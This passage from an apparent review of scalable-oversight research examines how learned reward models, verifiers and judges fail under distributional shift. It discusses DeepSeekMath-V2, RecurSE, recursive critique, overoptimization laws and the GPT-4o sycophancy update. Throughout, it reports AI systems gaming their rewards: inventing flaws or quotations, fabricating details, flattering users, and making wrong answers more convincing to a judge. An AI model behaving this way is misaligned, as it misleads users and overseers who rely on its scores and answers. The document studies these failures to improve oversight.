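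Training higher in the tree put the right kind of inputs into the training data, so it is harder to explain why it did not help. In an appendix, the team suggests that the labels also got worse. The input summaries were poorer higher in the tree, and labelers agreed less when they found the inputs less coherent. The training may also have included too few tasks from the bottom of the tree. Only about a third were at height 0, where most of the work on a real book is done, and the best full-tree model lost some quality there while improving higher up. A later full-tree model was worse at every height, and the team could not rule out chance or a bug.

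The team suspected the reward model early on, but looked elsewhere because its loss and accuracy on lower tasks had not worsened significantly. They conceded that it might still have generalized worse during reinforcement learning. Before anyone read a whole book, labelers' ratings of separate tasks had already shown that the later model was worse. But those ratings could not reveal a false statement carried up from a lower task, which only someone who knew the book would notice. Once a reader suspected such a mistake, they could easily use the tree to trace an isolated fact back to its passage.

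### A verifier for the verifier

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a level that checks the reasons behind a judgment. *DeepSeekMath-V2* involves three roles:

| Role | Job | Source of its training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Lists the flaws in a proof and scores it | Experts' scores of proofs, and later the meta-verifier too |
| Meta-verifier | Scores the verifier's analysis | Experts' scores of such analyses |
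| Proof generator | Writes a proof and assesses it | Scores from the verifier |

The problems came from mathematics competitions. Experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal one. When the experts' score is s and the verifier predicts s′, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its answer follows the required format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, so the experts score it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0, but because of an imaginary mistake in another line, earns the full reward. The meta-verifier closes the loophole by checking whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The reward becomes

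R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

and an invented flaw now brings the last factor, and so the whole product, down.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had also supplied the training reward, so the average would rise whether the verifier stopped inventing flaws or learned to describe invented flaws more convincingly. Experts could have told which had happened by scoring a sample of analyses from before and after the change.

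Where developers know the right explanation, they can replace the learned meta-verifier with a rule. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image verifiers to draw a box around whatever contradicts the prompt. The rule divides the overlap between this box and the correct one by the total area the two cover. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter verifier's score on a visual benchmark rose from 0.654 to 0.671, compared with 0.670 when a language model instead checked written explanations against the correct ones. A verifier can't use wording to raise the score of a badly placed box, but the method works only at levels of the stack where people already know the answers.

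Zhang and colleagues also found that multiplying the rewards for verdict and explanation worked less well than treating the two as separate tasks. When a yes-or-no verdict is wrong, the product is zero and the verifier learns nothing about how to explain. A verifier with few correct verdicts therefore gets little training in explanation.

DeepSeek's proof generator has to assess its own work in the verifier's format. Its reward is

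R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the product of two factors, one for how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's and one for the quality of its self-analysis. Shao and colleagues intended this to favor admitting errors over false claims of correctness. The table applies the formula to a flawed proof, assuming full marks for format and self-analysis.

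| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (finds the flaw) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (finds the flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 (misses the flaw) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (misses the flaw) | 1 | 1 |

The generator gains 0.24 by admitting a flaw that the verifier finds and loses 0.24 by admitting one that the verifier misses, so the formula encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can already find.

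### When models supply the labels

As DeepSeek's generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to label new proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

1. The verifier analyzes each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses survive the vote, the proof gets their score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. The procedure discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

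The meta-verifier examines only the flaws that the verifier reports, so a flaw that no analysis mentions results in a label of 1. Repeating the analysis helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If the verifier has a 1% chance of catching a flaw in each analysis, 64 independent analyses will all miss it 53% of the time.

Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and experts' judgments, but they give no figures. Because the checks involved experts, they could reveal errors that the meta-verifier's own scores could not. Even with a high rate of agreement, the procedure could miss many flawed proofs. For example, if 200 of 1,000 new proofs are flawed, and the procedure gives 50 of them a 1 and labels everything else correctly, it agrees with the experts on 95% of the proofs but passes a quarter of the flawed ones. A check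 on the final labels would also leave out discarded proofs, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

The finished system provides better evidence. Experts marked its best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also fully solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. Any errors the levels passed to each other did not prevent excellent results on these problems. But the training problems also came from competitions, so this was a mild test of distributional shift.

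Evaluators accept flawed proofs more easily in advanced mathematics. On *AdvancedMathBench*, which uses undergraduate and doctoral problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected invalid proofs for sound reasons only 55.8% of the time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) ran several verification methods three times each on 21 research-level proofs. Three standard methods repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs and found nonexistent gaps in some of the valid ones, so more runs would probably not have helped. An agent that checked the proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones.

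A second model may also miss the errors. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron models with a reward design that largely followed DeepSeek's, but without the reward for self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its internal verifier had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models that the team used afterwards. Both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

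Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". It lowered accuracy by only two points, but the models' combined estimate for those two problems was about four points, twice the official result. The two sets of judges had also tracked each other closely throughout the run, which would normally be a sign of reliability.

### A judge rewarded by its own copy

In *RecurSE*, Liu and colleagues used no human labels in the training reward. A judge reads a response and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion and answers yes or no. A copy of the judge, called the checker, then scores the judge's reasoning, and this score is the judge's only reward. After every training step, the checker receives the judge's new parameters. People supplied labels only for a monitoring set of 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria.

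In the simplest design, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the checker answers yes or no on whether the judge assessed that criterion correctly. The reward is the share of yes answers from the checker. Since both roles use the same model, an update that makes the judge answer yes more often does the same to the checker, so the reward can rise without any improvement in judgment. To prevent this, the team replaced the checker's yes or no answers with a single score from 0 to 4. The table compares the two designs between steps 10 and 100 of training.

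| | Yes-or-no checker | 0-to-4 checker |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share of yes answers | 73.0% → 79.1% | 70.7% → 69.5% |
| Reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Accuracy on the monitoring set | 72.9% → 73.0% | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The reward rose more in the run where accuracy barely changed, so a developer who saw only the reward curves would have chosen the wrong design. The team also closed a cruder loophole, in which a judge could write its own score of 4, by giving no reward to any judge output that contains the checker's score marker.

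To decide when to stop training, Liu and colleagues track two quantities on the monitoring set. A is the judge's accuracy on individual criteria. The other is the checker's error e, which compares the score S that it gave with the score U that the judge deserved. They set U to four times the share of criteria that the judge got right, and e is the average of |S − U| / 4. The validity index combines the two:

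V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

The checker's error can double during training because the judge learns from differences between scores. The judge makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the checker scores each one. If each score is off by e on average, the difference between two scores can be off by up to 2e on average.

The longest set of measurements comes from Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

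| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the monitoring set | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error, in points out of 4 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Validity index V | about 0.60 | 0.74 | about 0.70 |
| Accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

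Accuracy on the monitoring set was about two points higher at step 200 than at step 130, but the step-200 judge was worse than the untrained model at rating summaries. It was also worse on the full list of criteria for the same prompts. The step-130 checkpoint, which had the highest V, beat the untrained model on all four outside benchmarks, while the step-180 checkpoint, which had the highest monitored accuracy, beat it on only two. The late checkers had become lenient, giving 3s and 4s to mediocre reasoning and occasionally inventing quotations to justify a high score.

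The monitoring set is too small to establish the late decline by itself. The 95% confidence interval for V at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the value at step 200. The decline is more credible because the checker's error also fell and then rose on the medical conversations, which comprise 1,459 prompts with physicians' labels. The other models showed less of this pattern. For Google's Gemma-4-E4B, selecting by accuracy alone gave the same checkpoint as selecting by V, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model declined little by the end of a shorter run.

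Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and checker need to improve together. A checker frozen at the start limited the judge to 62.7% on the monitoring set, but a separate 27-billion-parameter checker that also never changed did much better. At the end of training, the judge trained by this outside checker beat the judge whose checker improved with it on summaries (correlation of 0.459 against 0.345) and on comparisons of two responses (accuracy of 79.4% against 77.8%), but did worse on medical conversations (79.7% against 82.9%). The outside checker may have limited what the judge could learn, but it could not become more lenient as the judge changed.

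The team also used preferences from the step-130 judge to train a 27-billion-parameter model, whose score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 80.9% to 81.5%. Preferences from the untrained judge lowered the score to 79.0%. The team did not try preferences from the step-200 judge, so we don't know how much the judge's late decline would affect a model trained on its preferences.

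### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging becomes easier at each successive level of critique. At the first level, someone answers a multiple-choice question. A critic then compares two answers and gives a verdict, a second-order critic compares two critiques, and a third-order critic compares two second-order critiques. Each critic also sees the earlier work. The study measures accuracy and confidence at every level, but it trains no models, so it does not test how a reward model performs under distributional shift.

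The participants were 32 university graduates in China. In some tests people judged other people's work, and in others they judged answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. The table gives their accuracy, with average confidence on a five-point scale in parentheses. In the first column, people answered the questions alone.

| Whose work, and subject | Answer | Critique | Second-order | Third-order |
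|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mathematics | 66.3% (3.19) | 82.5% (3.86) | 90.6% (3.98) | 93.8% (4.03) |
| People, English | 49.1% (3.07) | 58.1% (3.25) | 60.9% (3.52) | 67.2% (3.77) |
| 7B model, mathematics | 43.8% (2.19) | 53.1% (2.58) | 56.3% (3.16) | 54.7% (3.11) |
| 72B model, mathematics | 43.8% (2.19) | 68.8% (3.38) | 70.3% (3.63) | 65.6% (3.47) |
| 7B model, English | 34.4% (3.23) | 59.4% (3.75) | 67.2% (3.77) | 64.1% (3.80) |
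| 72B model, English | 34.4% (3.23) | 67.2% (3.88) | 64.1% (3.86) | 71.9% (3.81) |

When people judged people, accuracy and confidence rose together at every level. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from having more attempts to look at. A second-order critique takes about as much work as five answers, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among that many. In mathematics, the vote reached 81.8% and the critique 90.6%. On civil-service exam questions, the vote reached 83.6% and the critique 85.9%, a difference of less than two of the 64 questions.

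When people judged models, accuracy fell at the third order in three of the four tests. Each drop was one to three questions, so the drops may be due to chance. Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy in 10 of the 12 steps between levels. Both exceptions were at the third order in English. With the 7B model, confidence rose slightly while accuracy fell, and with the 72B model, confidence fell slightly while accuracy rose.

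Confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy across subjects. People working alone on the harder questions were more confident in English, where they got 34.4% right, than in mathematics, where they got 43.8% right. A rise in confidence may be informative within one subject even if the same confidence level means something different in another. When a layered scheme moves to a new kind of task, confidence levels from earlier tasks would be a poor basis for deciding how much confidence is enough.

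Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the models always got right or always got wrong, since identical outputs leave critics nothing to compare. This excluded cases in which every answer and critique might share one mistake. Their tests of models judging models, which used questions the models found difficult, show what can happen in such cases. Qwen2.5-14B's critique was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time as a first-level critic, but from two wrong critiques only 2.7% of the time at the third order.

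### Where errors grew and where they shrank

These results allow a rough estimate of a, the number of errors that each inherited error causes, in the earlier model of error growth, e_(k+1) = a · e_k + b. When people judged people's mathematics, the error rate fell from 33.7% to 17.5%, then to 9.4% and 6.3%. Since b cannot be negative, a was at most 0.52, 0.54 and 0.67 at the three steps. In English, a was at most 0.82, 0.93 and 0.84.

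The figures for Qwen2.5-14B imply almost no damping. If each of two answers is wrong 30% of the time, about 28% of the critiques will be wrong when the errors are independent, and about 31% when the two answers are always wrong together.

| Study | What people checked | Was shift measured? | What happened to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Each summary against its direct input, then whole books | Not systematically | Accumulated with height |
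| Shao and colleagues | Early proofs and analyses, some automatic labels, then the final proofs | No | Unknown between levels; most final competition proofs were correct |
| Liu and colleagues | A monitoring set that never affected the reward | Yes, through outside benchmarks | Shrank, then grew late in training |
| Wen and colleagues | Verdicts against known answers | No, since nothing was trained | Shrank among people; mostly passed through models |

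Errors shrank most clearly when the upper-level evaluators had independent knowledge of the task. The people who judged mathematics could solve two-thirds of the problems without help, so they had a basis for rejecting a bad critique. The labelers in the book project had not read the book, so they lacked that basis.

Newer designs try to give the upper level an independent source of information. *AdvancedMathBench* trained a verifier using a meta-verifier that sees an expert's annotation of each proof. This meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works without such annotations. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a single model that divides a task, solves the parts and writes the criteria for judging them. Its training rewards criteria that rank attempts in line with verified outcomes. Both methods need some results that people or programs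 can verify directly.

Of the four main studies, only the book project gave upper levels a broader task than lower ones. In the other three, every level worked on the same proof, response or question, so their results provide little evidence about the shift a broader task would cause.

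## Training runs in which the score rose and the quality did not

The theorems described earlier show that a reward model can be accurate on its training data and still reward a bad policy. Researchers have looked for such failures by watching policies train. To see whether quality rises with the score, they need a second measure that is not used in training.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

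Atari games supply such a measure, because each has an official score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games and hid the score from them. The reward model learned from comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the true score compared the clips instead of a person. The agent and the reward model trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons per run.

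The experiment mentioned earlier, also from this study, trained new agents against frozen reward models taken from the best run of each game. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained the usual way in any game, although their task should have been easier because the reward model had already finished learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found behaviors that the reward model overrated.

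Each of these reward models had already trained a successful agent. A likely explanation is that the comparisons they learned from mostly showed the first agent's behavior, with its mistakes and discoveries in a particular order. A new agent makes different mistakes and can reach situations that no comparison covered.

During joint training, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures only with frozen reward models, and they conclude that online feedback prevents such failures in Atari. But in most of these runs the labels came from the true score, which nobody has at level 2 of a layered scheme.

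### True reward and distance from the starting policy

Written answers have no official score, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

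They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Two formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

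| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 147 responses gives the best result, and choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from six. The chosen response's proxy score rises with every row of the table, because a larger sample has a higher maximum on average. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147. The last row lies far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

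Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore allows more training and a better policy, but the gold score still falls eventually. Larger policies gained less from training, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller policies.

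Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from distributional shift, as the policy moves outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would not explain the decline. Selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for that noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

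In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts at different points in a training run. They found that the reward model's scores for the two responses in a pair moved closer together over time, and concluded that the model was losing its ability to tell responses apart. But the responses may also have become more alike in quality, and only measuring the reward model's accuracy could rule that out.

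### What later studies confirmed and revised

The formula for reinforcement learning also works for DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

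σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt, and even a perfect choice among those yields a limited gain. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further optimization adds little and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts, so moving to a new kind of task would presumably lower it. With 300,000 comparisons, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.00001 cuts the ceiling from 4.2σ to 2.0σ. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. The team only selected or reweighted existing responses, so the rule still needs to be tested on trained policies.

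Training new reward models on fresh labels helps, but each additional round helps less. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β · d · ln k to the final gold score. By this formula, the second round adds 0.69 · β · d and the fourth only 0.29 · β · d. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and simulated labels. Overoptimization decreased, most when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

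In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one reward model was trained only on an expert model's numerical scores. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimized it again within 200 steps every time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted overoptimization much better.

The gold score does not have to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, for example, that an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

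Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps and saw the gold score plateau. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. They credit the KL penalty with preventing a decline, and the gold score did fall slightly when they loosened it. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty has much the same effect as stopping early.

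Some kinds of answers changed more than the average score showed. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and towns, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
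| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model favored confident details, and the Llama one favored advice on how to look up the answer. Both were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. Few of the prompts in those comparisons were unanswerable questions, so no one could have predicted either failure from the accuracy test.

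A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges on pairs of human-written stories, then used them to train policies that write stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the human stories than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger gold judge. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge had reached by the same step.

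The team also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human stories, but nobody measured its accuracy on the policies' stories. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### A model that learned to convince its own judge

For mathematics, an answer key can replace the gold model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school problems and judge its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

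The pass rate combines the judge's treatment of right and wrong answers. Before training, 21% of the answers were right and the judge accepted 96% of those, along with 65% of the wrong ones:

0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 ≈ 0.72

In the run that Zhou analyzed in most detail, the judge came to accept 91% of the wrong answers. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the acceptance rate rose not only because the judge had become more lenient. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones in a control experiment, the judge's pass rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

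Other models were also more likely to accept the new errors. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree let through 55%, up from 44%. Developers who checked the run with a judge from another company would also have seen apparent progress.

The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it had the necessary knowledge. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before considering the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers in a smaller sample. Telling it to recompute the answer had left that figure at 72%. Writing an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a related test on code, it made a weak judge slightly worse.

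Several features of the experiment made the failure more severe. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. When reasoning was allowed, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points, partly because fewer answers were wrong. The judge was also poor from the start, which a test against the answer key would have shown before training. When a Gemma model was both policy and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

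### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

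Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, because OpenAI could have built such a test, and it later said it would.

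This looks more like a badly chosen signal than a case of distributional shift. The trial users liked the replies, so the reward based on user ratings probably predicted their approval well. If shift had been the main problem, that reward would have favored replies that users disliked. The mistake was to treat immediate approval as a measure of a good answer, and even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would have had the same flaw.

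Distributional shift may still have contributed. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, so the ratings may have been a good guide to the quality of replies from earlier, less agreeable models. They could have become less reliable as training made flattery more common. OpenAI's accounts don't report how well each reward signal matched careful human judgments before and after the update, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

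### Which failures come to light

Every failure in this section was detected through something other than the reward being optimized, such as a game score, an answer key or complaints from users. DeepSeek noticed that its helpfulness reward model was encouraging worse answers by rating them highly, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) illustrates the problem with a decline in performance on complex reasoning tasks. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points.

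Known cases therefore don't show how often such failures happen. Suppose developers carry out 100 training runs, measure quality independently in only 20 of them, and find 5 failures. Known failures make up 5% of all runs, but the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The 25% rate among the 20 measured runs would be a fair estimate for the rest only if both groups of tasks were equally prone to failure. In layered schemes they may not be, because the measured tasks are ones people can check, and the learned evaluator may fail more often on tasks they can't.

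The published cases also overstate the problem in some ways. Researchers who study overoptimization often create conditions that encourage it, as Gao and colleagues did by removing the KL penalty from most of their runs. Researchers are also less likely to write a paper about a run in which quality and score rise together.

An independent measure may still miss some failures, because it is often another model. If a gold model and a proxy overrate the same responses, both scores rise and the run looks successful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their setup, which leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

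Many developers of self-improving systems don't run the checks that could reveal these failures. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems that their creators describe as recursively self-improving. Only 60% of the studies tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and only 22% checked the results of two or more repeat runs. Repeat runs matter because these failures do not occur every time. In Zhou's experiments with Gemma, a team that ran the training once would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no inflation.

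## Detecting errors without new labels

When people can't label a reward model's new inputs, developers can still look for warning signs in the model's scores, its internal states, or its disagreement with other reward models. None of these signs proves that a judgment is wrong, because unlabeled data alone can't reveal accuracy. A sign is useful only if it appears more often when the reward model makes mistakes.

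### Warning signs in the scores

The simplest detectors need only the scores. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, borrowed one from image classification, the energy score. For two responses with scores r_A and r_B, it is

E = −log(e^r_A + e^r_B)

High energy counts as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. The reasoning comes from classifiers, whose output for a class tends to rise as an image looks more like that class's training images. If the outputs for all classes are low, the image resembles none of the training images.

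The team tested an open-source reward model on comparisons of English summaries. To create a shift, the team machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results over the three languages.

| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | | |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
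| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The last two columns measure detection. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

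The false-positive rate at 95% is the share of unfamiliar cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar cases pass, so lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention. One can also define the rate the other way round, as the share of familiar cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases.

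The detector is weak under either convention. If 1,000 familiar pairs arrive with 50 whose responses are in another language, the threshold flags 50 of the familiar pairs but only 14 of the translated ones, so it misses 36 and more than three-quarters of its alarms are false. If the prompts are in another language too, it flags 20 of the 50. Under the other convention, the same rates would mean that it flags 47 or 48 of the 50, but also between 600 and 715 familiar pairs.

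LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. With mild corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With extreme corruption, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The energy score also worked better on extreme corruption than on mild. Confidence and the energy score were therefore both least useful as warning signs for mild shifts, and the results for translated text resembled those for corrupting about 15% of the words. The results for extreme corruption are less meaningful, because the original human preference may not apply to two nearly random strings of words.

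Changing the prompts reduced accuracy less than the team expected, even when the new prompts were completely random. This suggests that the reward model scored the summaries partly without using the text they summarized. Such a model would have trouble detecting a false statement in a well-written summary, and might give that summary a high score with high confidence.

The energy score is also poorly suited to reward models. It depends on how high the model's scores are, which training doesn't determine because the loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.2, while scores of −1.0 and −2.5 give 0.8, although the predicted preference is the same.

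Overoptimization makes this worse because a high score always lowers the energy. If a policy produces a badly overrated response with a score of 8, the energy is about −8 or lower. The detector would then classify the response as more familiar than almost any other, even though developers most need to catch responses of this kind.

### Distance from familiar responses

Other detectors measure how far a response's internal representation, the list of numbers used to compute its score, lies from those of familiar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model designed with such a detector in mind.

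InfoRM compresses each response X into a representation S that should keep only what matters for the human choice Y. Training maximizes an approximation of

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors representations that predict the choice. The second penalizes any other information about the response, and β sets the balance. Information theorists call this an information bottleneck.

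The detector then works in four steps:

1. Compute representations for responses from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Record their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
2. For each response from the policy in training, with representation s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
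3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least this far from the mean.
4. Flag the response if this probability is below 1%, and track the share of flagged responses during training.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response one unit from the mean along the first number has D² = 1, and a response one unit away along the second has D² = 100, even though their straight-line distances from the mean are equal. The 1% cutoff is 9.2, so the detector flags only the second response.

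Miao and colleagues trained policies based on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to flag responses with known symptoms of overoptimization, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across 15 datasets, the flagged responses lay much farther from the mean than the others. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

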